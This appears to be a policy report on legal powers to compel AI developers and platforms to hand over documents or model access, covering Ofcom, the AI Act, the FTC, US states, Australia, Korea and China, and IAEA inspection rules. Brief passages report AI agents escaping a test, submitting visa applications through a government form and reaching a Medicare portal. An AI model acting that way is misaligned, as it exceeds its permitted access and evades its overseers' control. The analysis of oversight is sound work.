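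Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025. The following March it fined the site another £520,000, mostly for missing age checks. 4chan refused to pay, LBC (2026) reported.

By then 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum that Ofcom accused of ignoring its requests, had gone to court in Washington. They claimed the Act violated their constitutional rights to free speech and to protection from unreasonable searches. They also argued that Ofcom had bypassed the US–UK treaty on legal assistance by emailing its notices, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* (2026).

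Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan's case against Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, on 15 September 2026. He found that Ofcom is part of the British state and that American law gives foreign states immunity from such suits. He said the forums that sued wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (The Straits Times, *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*, 2026).

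Ofcom won, but the judge described obstacles to enforcement that should worry any regulator in its position. Because 4chan has no assets outside the United States, Ofcom would probably have to collect its fines through American courts. Those courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they need not enforce foreign penalties even when no constitutional right is at stake. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes these remarks and treats them as settling the matter, but he is 4chan's lawyer, and remarks of this kind do not bind other judges.

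The objection to enforcing foreign penalties is well established, however, and an AI developer could raise it without arguing about free speech. Most American states' laws on foreign money judgments exclude fines. The 2019 Hague convention on foreign judgments would not help enforce them either, because it excludes administrative matters. Morrison Foerster's *The Trials of Enforcing US Judgments in England* notes that the United States has signed the convention but not ratified it.

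Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs on 20 October that companies had paid two of the 11 fines issued under the Act. She accepted that foreign courts might make some of the rest impossible to recover. But only three of the 11 services were still open to British users without the protections Ofcom wanted, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines* (2026). The other eight had made changes or blocked British visitors.

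Companies with a large British business behave differently. Meta, X and TikTok went to the High Court in London to fight Ofcom notices requiring figures on how they moderate content, and X complained that complying would cost millions of pounds. They lost on 30 October 2026. The Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026) explains that the judges let Ofcom decide what information it needs, provided the decision is rational. A company that calls a notice disproportionate must prove how much the notice adds to what the Act already requires it to spend. Ofcom can also send notices to anyone it believes has the information, a wider power than Article 91 gives the Commission.

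The Australian case took three years. In February 2023 the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent Twitter 31 questions about child sexual abuse material on its platform. Twitter merged into X Corp three weeks later. X sent a report on the deadline of 29 March, but left some questions blank and answered others only in part. It supplied more information on 5 May, after the regulator complained.

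eSafety fined the company A$610,500 that October. X argued that it was not liable for a notice addressed to Twitter, which no longer existed, and lost in 2024 and again on appeal in 2025. eSafety (2024) warned that a victory for X might have let foreign companies escape Australian duties by merging with each other. AI developers also merge and restructure, so a law on AI information requests would do well to settle who inherits them.

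X eventually admitted the breach, and on 21 May 2026 the Federal Court of Australia ordered it to pay a penalty of A$650,000 and A$100,000 in costs (*eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)*, 2026). The maximum penalty was A$687,500, a small sum for X. The regulator had received the missing answers in May 2023, before the litigation, so the penalty was for a delay of about five weeks. The litigation also established that X had to answer, which may make the next notice easier to enforce.

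### Laws that forbid an answer

A company may also refuse because its own government forbids it to comply. France's 1968 blocking statute, widened in 1980, prohibits people from handing over economic, industrial or technical information as evidence for foreign proceedings, unless the request comes through a treaty. Offenders risk six months in prison and a fine of €18,000, or €90,000 for a company. Since 2022 a French company that receives such a request has had to report it to a government office, which advises on whether the statute applies.

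The French law has been weak because prosecutors have hardly used it. In a 1987 case about the aircraft maker Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that the law did not stop American courts from ordering a French company to produce evidence. A foreign court is more likely to take a ban seriously if companies are actually punished for breaking it.

Chinese rules are a more serious obstacle. Companies need approval before giving foreign authorities data stored in China, and the Nuctech order shows that Beijing is willing to forbid cooperation in a particular case. A Chinese developer under investigation by the AI Office could face a fine in Europe for withholding information and a penalty in China for providing it. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* suggests that companies in this position may have to ask the Chinese authorities for an exemption, which would let Beijing decide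 what the Commission sees. The Office could still test any model whose weights the developer had published.

The United States has no general blocking statute, but several of its laws could have a similar effect. Companies may not disclose classified information, which could cover a developer's work for the military. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars email and cloud companies from giving the content of customers' communications to foreign governments. It is unclear how far this applies to chatbot conversations. The Act would not normally cover a developer's own safety tests.

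Export controls pose a greater threat to model access. Under American rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export, even inside the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, but in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. If a similar order were in force when the Office requested access, the developer could not comply with both the order and the request.

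The US government can also put pressure on the regulators themselves. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that he considered unfair to American technology companies. The Commission fined X €120 million that December, partly for denying researchers access to public data. Later that month the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the EU's platform law, and on four campaigners against online hate and disinformation. These actions made it politically riskier for the Commission to demand information, though they did not make it illegal for companies to comply.

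Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, would go further by removing foreign regulators' immunity and letting Americans sue them over censorship orders, according to a passage by Byrne in Tsai (2026), *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*. Byrne campaigns for such a law. Both bills were still pending in October. A demand for a developer's safety tests isn't obviously censorship, so the effect on AI regulators would depend on how the final text defined censorship.

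### Asking the other country for help

A regulator can avoid these conflicts by asking the company's home government or courts to obtain the evidence. The oldest method is the letter rogatory, a request from a court in one country to a court in another. Courts use it under the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970 to obtain testimony and documents in civil and commercial cases. It is poorly suited to a regulator checking whether a developer complies with the AI Act, because the regulator has no court of its own and usually no civil case.

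American law offers more help to foreign proceedings than the convention does. Section 1782 of Title 28 of the US Code lets a federal court order a person in its district to testify or to produce "a document or other thing" for a foreign proceeding. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a competition case before the European Commission could qualify. The Commission had opposed this interpretation because it did not want companies to use American courts to get around its own procedures. The lower court later denied AMD's request for an order.

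The Commission could try to use the same section against an AI developer that refused a request. The judge would have discretion to refuse, and would weigh the burden on the developer and the risk to its secrets. The Commission would most naturally ask for documents and interviews. The words "other thing" might cover a copy of a model, but no court is known to have ordered a developer to hand one over. It would be even more unusual for a judge to supervise weeks of testing in which evaluators choose each question based on the last answer.

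Mutual legal assistance treaties let governments help each other with criminal investigations, for example by obtaining bank records and witness statements or carrying out searches. Ofcom's notices fit this purpose better than the AI Act's do, because they are backed by criminal penalties while the AI Act's fines are administrative. The EU's agreement with the United States also helps administrative authorities, but only when they expect a prosecution or a referral to prosecutors. A search might recover a developer's files, and conceivably a copy of a model, but the treaties provide no way to run an evaluation with the developer's cooperation.

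The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is of limited use for getting information from AI developers. It requires American communications and cloud providers to give American investigators data under their control, even when the data is abroad. It also allows agreements, such as those with Britain and Australia, that let a foreign government send orders straight to American providers. These orders must concern serious crime and cannot target Americans. They cover customers' communications and account records, not a developer's weights or test reports.

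None of these routes gives a regulator the access that Article 92 provides for. The most plausible way to get documents is an American court order under Section 1782. To test a model, the regulator needs either the developer's cooperation or a host state willing and able to compel the developer.

### A developer that leaves

An information demand is hardest to enforce against a developer that has no assets in the country making the demand and is willing to give up its customers there. Something close to this happened in Italy in January 2025, when the data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Two days after announcing its questions, the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The order limited the service in Italy, but a ban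 does not give the authority the information it requested.

Ofcom has repeatedly had this problem with pornography sites. Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures* describes four providers that have blocked British visitors after investigations. Two of them still owe Ofcom answers and face penalties of £200 a day until they respond or until 26 January 2027. Blocking British visitors did not cancel Ofcom's demands, but Ofcom has few ways to enforce them.

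British courts can order a site blocked or its income cut off, but not merely because it has failed to pay a fine after withdrawing from the UK. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom's head of online safety proposes to change that (Griffiths, 2026). The letter also suggests orders against sites that have withdrawn but could easily return. Such orders might deter a company that hopes to come back, but would have no effect on one that has left for good.

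The Commission would be in a similar position. It could still ask a developer that had left the market whether it had complied while its model was on sale, and could fine it for not answering, within the time limits. It could not order the withdrawal of a model that was no longer on sale, and an American court would be unlikely to enforce the fine.

The largest American developers would find it hard to leave so completely. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU because of uncertainty about regulation, but kept its social networks there. A company in that position still has European revenue that the Commission could seize. A developer that sells little in Europe has less to seize, and one that has not yet released a product may have nothing.

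A developer's models could still affect Europeans after it left the EU market, for instance if an agent escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July. The AI Act would give the Commission no basis for asking about the escape unless the Commission's contested reading of the testing exemption prevailed. If it did not, only the authorities of the country where the developer is based could compel it to explain what had happened, and only if their own law gave them the power.

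## What governments outside the EU can compel AI developers to hand over

An international AI agency that worked through its member states could obtain only what those states can compel developers to hand over. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, Congress has not given any federal agency a general power to test AI models for safety. American officials can use older powers that apply to companies in general, but voluntary arrangements give them much deeper access to AI developers.

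### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. According to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), each demand was more than 50 pages long, and the FTC asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations. If those include firms that test models, the FTC could obtain evidence that the developers didn't write, which the European Commission cannot demand under Article 91.

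A company that receives a civil investigative demand can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow it. If the company refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to order compliance, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it defies that order. This takes time, but judges usually enforce such demands if the material is reasonably relevant to the investigation.

The FTC has to connect its questions to consumers, and the Hugging Face break-in isn't obviously a consumer matter. But the FTC could argue that a company misled its customers if it advertised careful safeguards it did not have, which may be why it asked for marketing materials.

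For broader studies, the FTC can use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to file reports, even when it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. It used this power in January 2024 to ask five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about investments in AI developers, and in September 2025 to ask seven companies about companion chatbots. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of several hundred dollars a day, which is small for a large developer, but the FTC can also go to court.

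Nobody appears to have tested whether the FTC can compel a developer to hand over a model. The agency's rules cover electronically stored information, so it could argue that they cover model weights. It would have a stronger argument if it sued, because Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronically stored information, under conditions the judge sets. Courts have already ordered developers to hand over information in this way, including 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI.

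Under the US SAFE WEB Act of 2006, the FTC may also share confidential files with foreign law enforcement agencies and use its own powers to collect evidence for them. This makes it unusually useful to an international agency, because the Act's definition of a foreign law enforcement agency includes an organisation made up of foreign states, if it has investigative authority. But the foreign case must concern fraud, deception or conduct similar to what the FTC itself polices, and the Act expires in September 2027 unless Congress renews it.

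### Washington's lapsed and voluntary schemes

The federal government once required developers to report on their most powerful models. President Biden ordered this in October 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplying the military. The order covered any potentially dangerous general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

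A president withdrew the scheme, and a new order could restore it as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant part of the Act. Besides requiring reports, section 705 lets the president take sworn testimony and inspect a company's "premises or property" where this is needed to administer the Act, and anyone who refuses risks a year in prison. Biden's order did not use the inspection power on a model. The section also restricts disclosure of confidential information, so sharing results with an international agency would probably need a presidential decision.

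Today the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) relies on agreements with developers, and no subpoena has produced comparable access to models. CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

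An executive order of 2 June added another voluntary route. The National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models' cyber abilities are advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government access 30 days before release, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing or permit requirement. Yet that same month the government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two models, so it evidently had a stronger legal basis for restricting models than for examining them.

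The summer's break-ins led to more promises from AI developers. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer with access to its systems. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic then made its arrangement with METR, and OpenAI made one with its four assessors. No law stops either company from ending these arrangements.

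On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, so the government may never see the findings.

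The companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees will "aim" to meet by then too. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, though it might damage its reputation, and the FTC could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

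The administration has also tried to order companies to report incidents without a law requiring it. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials Trump appointed to lead on AI, declared that all AI companies must report and fix such incidents. Its statement called this a national security obligation but named no penalty or means of enforcement (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

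According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first formal meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out the government's approach. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is designing the reporting system. The incident practices that three federal agencies published on 16 October are voluntary (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

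By 12 November the group was leaning towards incentives. It recommended that agencies limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage reporting, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report. This could well bring in more reports from companies that fear lawsuits, but it gives officials no way to question a company that stays silent. Developers disclosed some of this year's incidents only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

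### California, New York and Illinois

American states have gone further than Congress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries give the state some information about unreleased models, which few other laws do. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

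California's Act only requires developers to send certain documents. It doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services demand other information or test a model. The attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation, as any state attorney general can under state law. California may pass incident reports to the federal government and to other state bodies, but the Act does not list foreign governments or international bodies as recipients.

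New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois will require audits from 2028. These should produce evidence that the developer did not write itself, but an auditor's access to a model does not give state officials the same access.

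All these laws may be short-lived. The Trump administration wants to override state AI laws, and a bipartisan draft bill in June would have temporarily suspended some of them, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An international agency that relied on California or New York for information could lose that source if Congress overrode or suspended their laws.

### Britain, South Korea and China

The UK AI Security Institute has probably tested more leading models than any other government body outside the United States, but entirely by agreement, since it has no legal power to demand a model. Other British regulators have such powers for narrower purposes. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to run a test or demonstrate in real time how its algorithms work. The Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content, so Ofcom could make a developer show how such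 a product handles illegal material. It could not use this power to find out whether the underlying model can design a weapon or escape from a test environment.

Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can order a company to let officials watch how it processes personal data. The Commissioner could use this power most easily on Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.

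South Korea's general AI law, the AI Basic Act, has been in force since 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. A foreign company without an office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it is large enough, for example if it has a million daily users there. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 calculations must assess and reduce risks and submit the results to the science ministry.

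If South Korea's science ministry suspects a breach of the AI Basic Act, Article 40 lets it demand materials and send officials into a company's offices to examine documents and other items. This power might extend to a model running on a computer in Seoul, but the Act does not mention weights or testing. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), for failing to appoint a representative or disobeying an order to correct a breach. There does not seem to be a separate fine for refusing the inspectors. The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A company might still comply to keep its Korean customers, but the penalty alone is unlikely to persuade it.

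China has the broadest powers on paper. Article 19 of its 2023 rules on generative AI services requires companies to tell inspectors where their training data came from, how much there is, how workers labelled it and how the algorithms work, and to provide "necessary" technical and data support. Companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must file their algorithms and pass a security assessment before launch, and officials test the models' answers, mainly for political content. Regulators can suspend services that break the rules and have foreign services blocked.

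China's 2023 rules exclude research that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China, much as the EU's AI Act exempts testing. But a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support the state's intelligence work, so a Chinese developer would be unwise to refuse a request on the ground that its model was unreleased. It is unclear whether Beijing would share what it learned with other governments, since Chinese companies need permission even to send their own data to foreign authorities.

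### Australia's Medicare inquiry

Australia had no law on AI models when it began an inquiry in 2026 into OpenAI's agents accessing a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. In such an inquiry, the portal operator's own logs can show when the agents connected, which pages they opened and what they sent. Only OpenAI's records of the agents' actions and reasoning can show why the agents went there, what instructions they had, whether they stored anything elsewhere, and whether OpenAI noticed at the time.

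An inquiry without statutory powers can only ask AI developers for records, and a parliamentary committee can't practically force an executive in San Francisco to appear. Australia's general laws provide some power to compel disclosure. Under the Privacy Act, the Information Commissioner can demand documents and answers when investigating a possible misuse of personal information, and the Act applies to foreign companies that do business in Australia, as OpenAI does. The Commissioner would have clear grounds if AI agents reached patients' records, but might not if they only reached a login page.

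A law in force since May 2025 also provides for a Cyber Incident Review Board, which studies serious cyber incidents without assigning blame. If a company involved in an incident turns down a voluntary request for documents, the Board can require it to produce them, but the penalty for refusing is small. X answered the eSafety Commissioner late and only in part, and its case shows that a foreign company can delay for weeks and litigate for years at little cost.

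None of these powers lets Australian officials rerun the agents, which would be the natural way to test whether an agent would enter the portal again or whether the developer's fix had worked. Without OpenAI's consent, officials would have to rely on the company's account, supplemented by Australia's own logs. Australia's national AI safety institute also depends on developers' cooperation.

### Which governments could open a frontier model

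| Authority | Who must answer | Documents or model access | Penalty for refusing | Reach over foreign firms | Passing results abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: FTC | Companies under investigation, their executives and others with evidence | Documents, answers and testimony; model testing possible in a lawsuit | Contempt, after a court order | Firms whose conduct affects US consumers | Allowed for foreign law enforcement agencies in similar cases, until September 2027 |
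| US: CAISI and the White House accord | Nobody; companies volunteer | Models before release; outside audits | None | Firms that agree | Depends on the agreements |
| US: California, New York, Illinois | Developers of the most advanced models | Incident reports and safety documents; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York | No general exemption for foreign firms | California lists only American recipients |
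| UK: AI Security Institute | Nobody; companies volunteer | Model testing | None | Firms that agree | Depends on the agreements |
| UK: Ofcom | Online services under the Act and others with relevant information | Documents, tests and demonstrations | Up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue; possible prosecution | Services with links to Britain | Allowed for listed overseas regulators |
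| China | Companies offering AI services to the public | Explanations of data and algorithms, technical support, tests before launch | Orders to correct, suspension, fines under other laws | Services offered in mainland China; regulators can have them blocked | The state decides |
| South Korea | AI companies serving Korean users | Documents and on-site inspection; model testing unclear | Up to 30 million won for defying a corrective order | Large firms need a domestic representative | No specific provision |
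| Australia: Information Commissioner | Organisations under a privacy investigation | Documents and answers | Modest for ignoring a demand | Firms doing business in Australia | Allowed for foreign privacy regulators |

China could now compel access to a leading model, at least one developed in China. The United States could probably do so through a lawsuit, or through the Defense Production Act if a president chose to use it that way, but either route would be contested in court. Britain can compel a demonstration of some products. South Korea might be able to gain access to a machine in its own territory, while Australia could obtain only documents.

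The United States and China could do the most, but their companies are the most likely to be inspected, and they have the least interest in letting foreigners see the results. An agency with every other country as a member could collect a fair number of documents about products sold in those countries. For an unreleased model at OpenAI or Anthropic, it would need the FTC to find a consumer issue, the president to order an inspection, or Congress to pass a law.

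## Inspection rights under IAEA safeguards and the Additional Protocol

Outside China, no government has a clear legal power to demand access to an unreleased AI model. By contrast, most governments have agreed by treaty to report their nuclear research to the IAEA and to admit its inspectors, even to workshops that hold no nuclear material.

These promises began with the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. Its members undertook never to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Article III requires the other members to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that sets out what the agency may check. Many have since accepted a further treaty, the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access.

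### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Safeguards agreements under the NPT follow a model that the IAEA published as INFCIRC/153. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and reports the material, its facilities and their designs to the agency. Inspectors check the accounts by weighing and measuring material, sealing containers and installing cameras that record what happens between visits.

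A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the government has declared it. But *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) notes that in practice the IAEA can inspect only what the government has declared. A 2002 IAEA booklet explains that even inside a declared facility, inspectors on routine visits generally saw only "strategic points", where they could best follow the flow of material.

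Iraq had a safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, without finding anything seriously wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter. More careful checks on the declared material would not have exposed the programme. An AI authority that reads only the documents a developer chooses to write is in much the same position as those earlier inspectors.

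The IAEA could tighten some of its methods under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for others. In May 1997 its Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee its work, approved the Model Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540).

### Reporting research as well as material

A state that accepts the Protocol must tell the IAEA about much more than its uranium and plutonium. It must describe every building on its declared nuclear sites, its uranium mines, the factories that make specialised equipment, and its trade in such equipment. It must also report research on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from mining uranium to storing waste), even if the research uses no nuclear material, and any government-approved plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years. The agency can ask the state to clarify any of this, and can compare one country's reported exports with another's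 reported imports.

The Additional Protocol covers nuclear research long before there is a plant to inspect, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts development before a model reaches the market. But a state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report research that its government does not control, according to Kerr and Nikitin. Private companies do most of the advanced AI research, so an AI treaty that copied this weaker duty would apply it to most of the research the treaty needed to cover.

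### One visit, from question to result

Suppose a state has declared a workshop that makes parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. Another state's export reports show that the workshop has bought far more components than its declared output would need. The IAEA can then ask to visit the workshop, which the Protocol calls "complementary access".

Before requesting access, the agency must give the state a chance to explain the discrepancy, unless it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. If the explanation is not convincing, the agency sends the government written notice at least 24 hours ahead, stating its reasons and what the inspectors intend to do. The inspectors should already have visas, because the Protocol requires states to issue them multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year. Officials of the host state may accompany the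 inspectors but may not delay them.

At the workshop, inspectors can look around, measure radiation, and read production and shipping records relevant to safeguards. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories examine for traces of nuclear material. Particles too small to see can show that somebody handled uranium and how enriched it was. Inspectors might therefore detect that a workshop had secretly tested its centrifuges with uranium, even after it had removed the machines. The IAEA's director general has told the Board that inspectors found processed uranium particles at three undeclared locations they visited in Iran in 2019 and 2020.

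The agency has 60 days to tell the state what its inspectors did. It must report any results that bear on its question within 30 days of establishing them.

What inspectors may do, and whether the state can offer something else, depends on the kind of place:

| Location | Minimum notice | What inspectors may do | If the state cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | 24 hours, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | No substitute allowed |
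| Uranium mines and mills, and certain stocks outside normal inspection | 24 hours | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, check records | No substitute allowed |
| Declared workshops and research centres without nuclear material | 24 hours | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, check records | Satisfy the agency by other means |
| Anywhere else the agency names | 24 hours | Take environmental samples; do more only if these leave the question open | Offer neighbouring locations or other means |

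The two-hour rule responds to Iraq's concealment of nuclear work at Tuwaitha. Inspectors already on a site can request access to other buildings there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances, which leaves little time to empty them.

A state that cannot give the IAEA access to a declared workshop must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency without delay by other means. It might offer records, photographs or a visit to an adjoining building. The agency in effect judges whether this is enough, because it decides what it can conclude about the state. The clause protects governments with a real legal or practical obstacle, such as an owner who refuses entry, but a government could also use it to delay.

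The Protocol does not allow the agency to check every declaration mechanically, so the agency has to choose its visits. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how its analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They devote the most effort to routes that a state could complete quickly or that involve the most sensitive material and processes. They rely particularly on complementary access to detect steps that a state might take in secret.

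### Managed access

Inspectors who can enter any workshop may see things unrelated to their inspection, including some that could help another country build a nuclear weapon. Under Article 7 of the model Protocol, a state can therefore ask for managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits. The limits may protect commercial secrets, the safety and security of the site, or information that would help spread nuclear weapons. Site staff might cover equipment, switch off screens or lead inspectors along a fixed route.

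Under the Additional Protocol, a state may not use limits on inspectors' access to stop the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that a location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Brazil had a similar dispute under its ordinary safeguards agreement. In 2004 it put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it had to protect its technology. After months of argument, the agency accepted an arrangement that let inspectors check the pipes and connections around the machines without a full view of them. This worked because inspectors wanted to track the uranium and could do so without learning how Brazil had built its centrifuges. An AI evaluator often has a harder task, because questions about what a model can do concern the thing the developer wants to protect.

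### Special inspections and North Korea's refusal

The IAEA could ask for access to undeclared places even before the Protocol. INFCIRC/153 allows a "special inspection" if the information from the state and from routine inspections is not enough for the agency to do its job. The agency must consult the state and obtain its agreement before entering any additional location. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to grant it without waiting for a dispute procedure to finish. After the discoveries in Iraq, the Board confirmed in 1992 that the agency had the right to conduct special inspections.

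North Korea tested it a year later. The country had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. The inspectors' samples pointed to several separations over a longer period, so North Korea could have had more plutonium than it had admitted. American satellite photographs showed two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like stores for waste from the separation work. Samples of that waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

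On 9 February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both places. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites with no nuclear purpose. Kerr and Nikitin note that neither kind of agreement exempts a site merely because it is military. After looking at the photographs, the Board called on North Korea on 25 February to comply within a month. On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Leaving would also have ended North Korea's safeguards agreement.

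The Board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. The Council's resolution of 11 May urged the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In October 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for new reactors and fuel oil. The two governments put off the inspections until much of the reactor work was complete, and the inspections never took place. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea again announced its withdrawal from the NPT the following January, and in 2006 it exploded its first nuclear device.

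The case can be read as a success in detection and a failure in gaining access. A few samples exposed a false declaration, and the Board ruled on it within two months of Blix's request. But the state that most needed inspecting could simply refuse, and the agency has rarely tried a special inspection anywhere else. The Protocol makes such a confrontation less necessary, since a request for access on 24 hours' notice does not accuse the state of anything and needs no Board decision. It still adds no way to force a state that refuses access to comply.

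### What follows a refusal

IAEA inspectors are unarmed and have no power to enter or search by force. If guards turn them away at a gate, they can only leave and report the refusal. European Commission officials inspecting a company's offices, by contrast, can call on the national police.

The director general first tries to settle the matter with the government, then reports to the Board. The Board can call on the state to cooperate or find that the agency can no longer verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material. It can also find the state in non-compliance, which the agency's Statute requires it to report to all member states and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's technical assistance to the state.

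The Board can find a state in breach by majority vote, and no country has a veto. INFCIRC/153 excludes such findings from arbitration, so a government cannot delay them through litigation as X did with its Australian fine.

The IAEA Board of Governors cannot impose economic sanctions. It can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block them. In 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency later concluded was very probably a nuclear reactor. Inspectors visited once, in 2008, but Syria refused their requests to return and to see other locations. The Board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011, and the Security Council took no action. The government that had refused access later fell, and Anews' *Syria says cooperation with UN agency supports transfer of peaceful nuclear technology* (2026) reports that the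 Board ended the finding on 9 September 2026, after Syria had met its technical and legal requirements.

A refusal has consequences even if the Council does not act. Other governments may restrict nuclear trade with the state or impose their own sanctions, and suppliers become wary. In most important cases, though, the agency's main power is to say publicly that it cannot vouch for a country.

### States without a Protocol

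Every NPT member except the five nuclear powers must have a safeguards agreement, but the Protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, 144 states had a Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, and 47 had a safeguards agreement without one.

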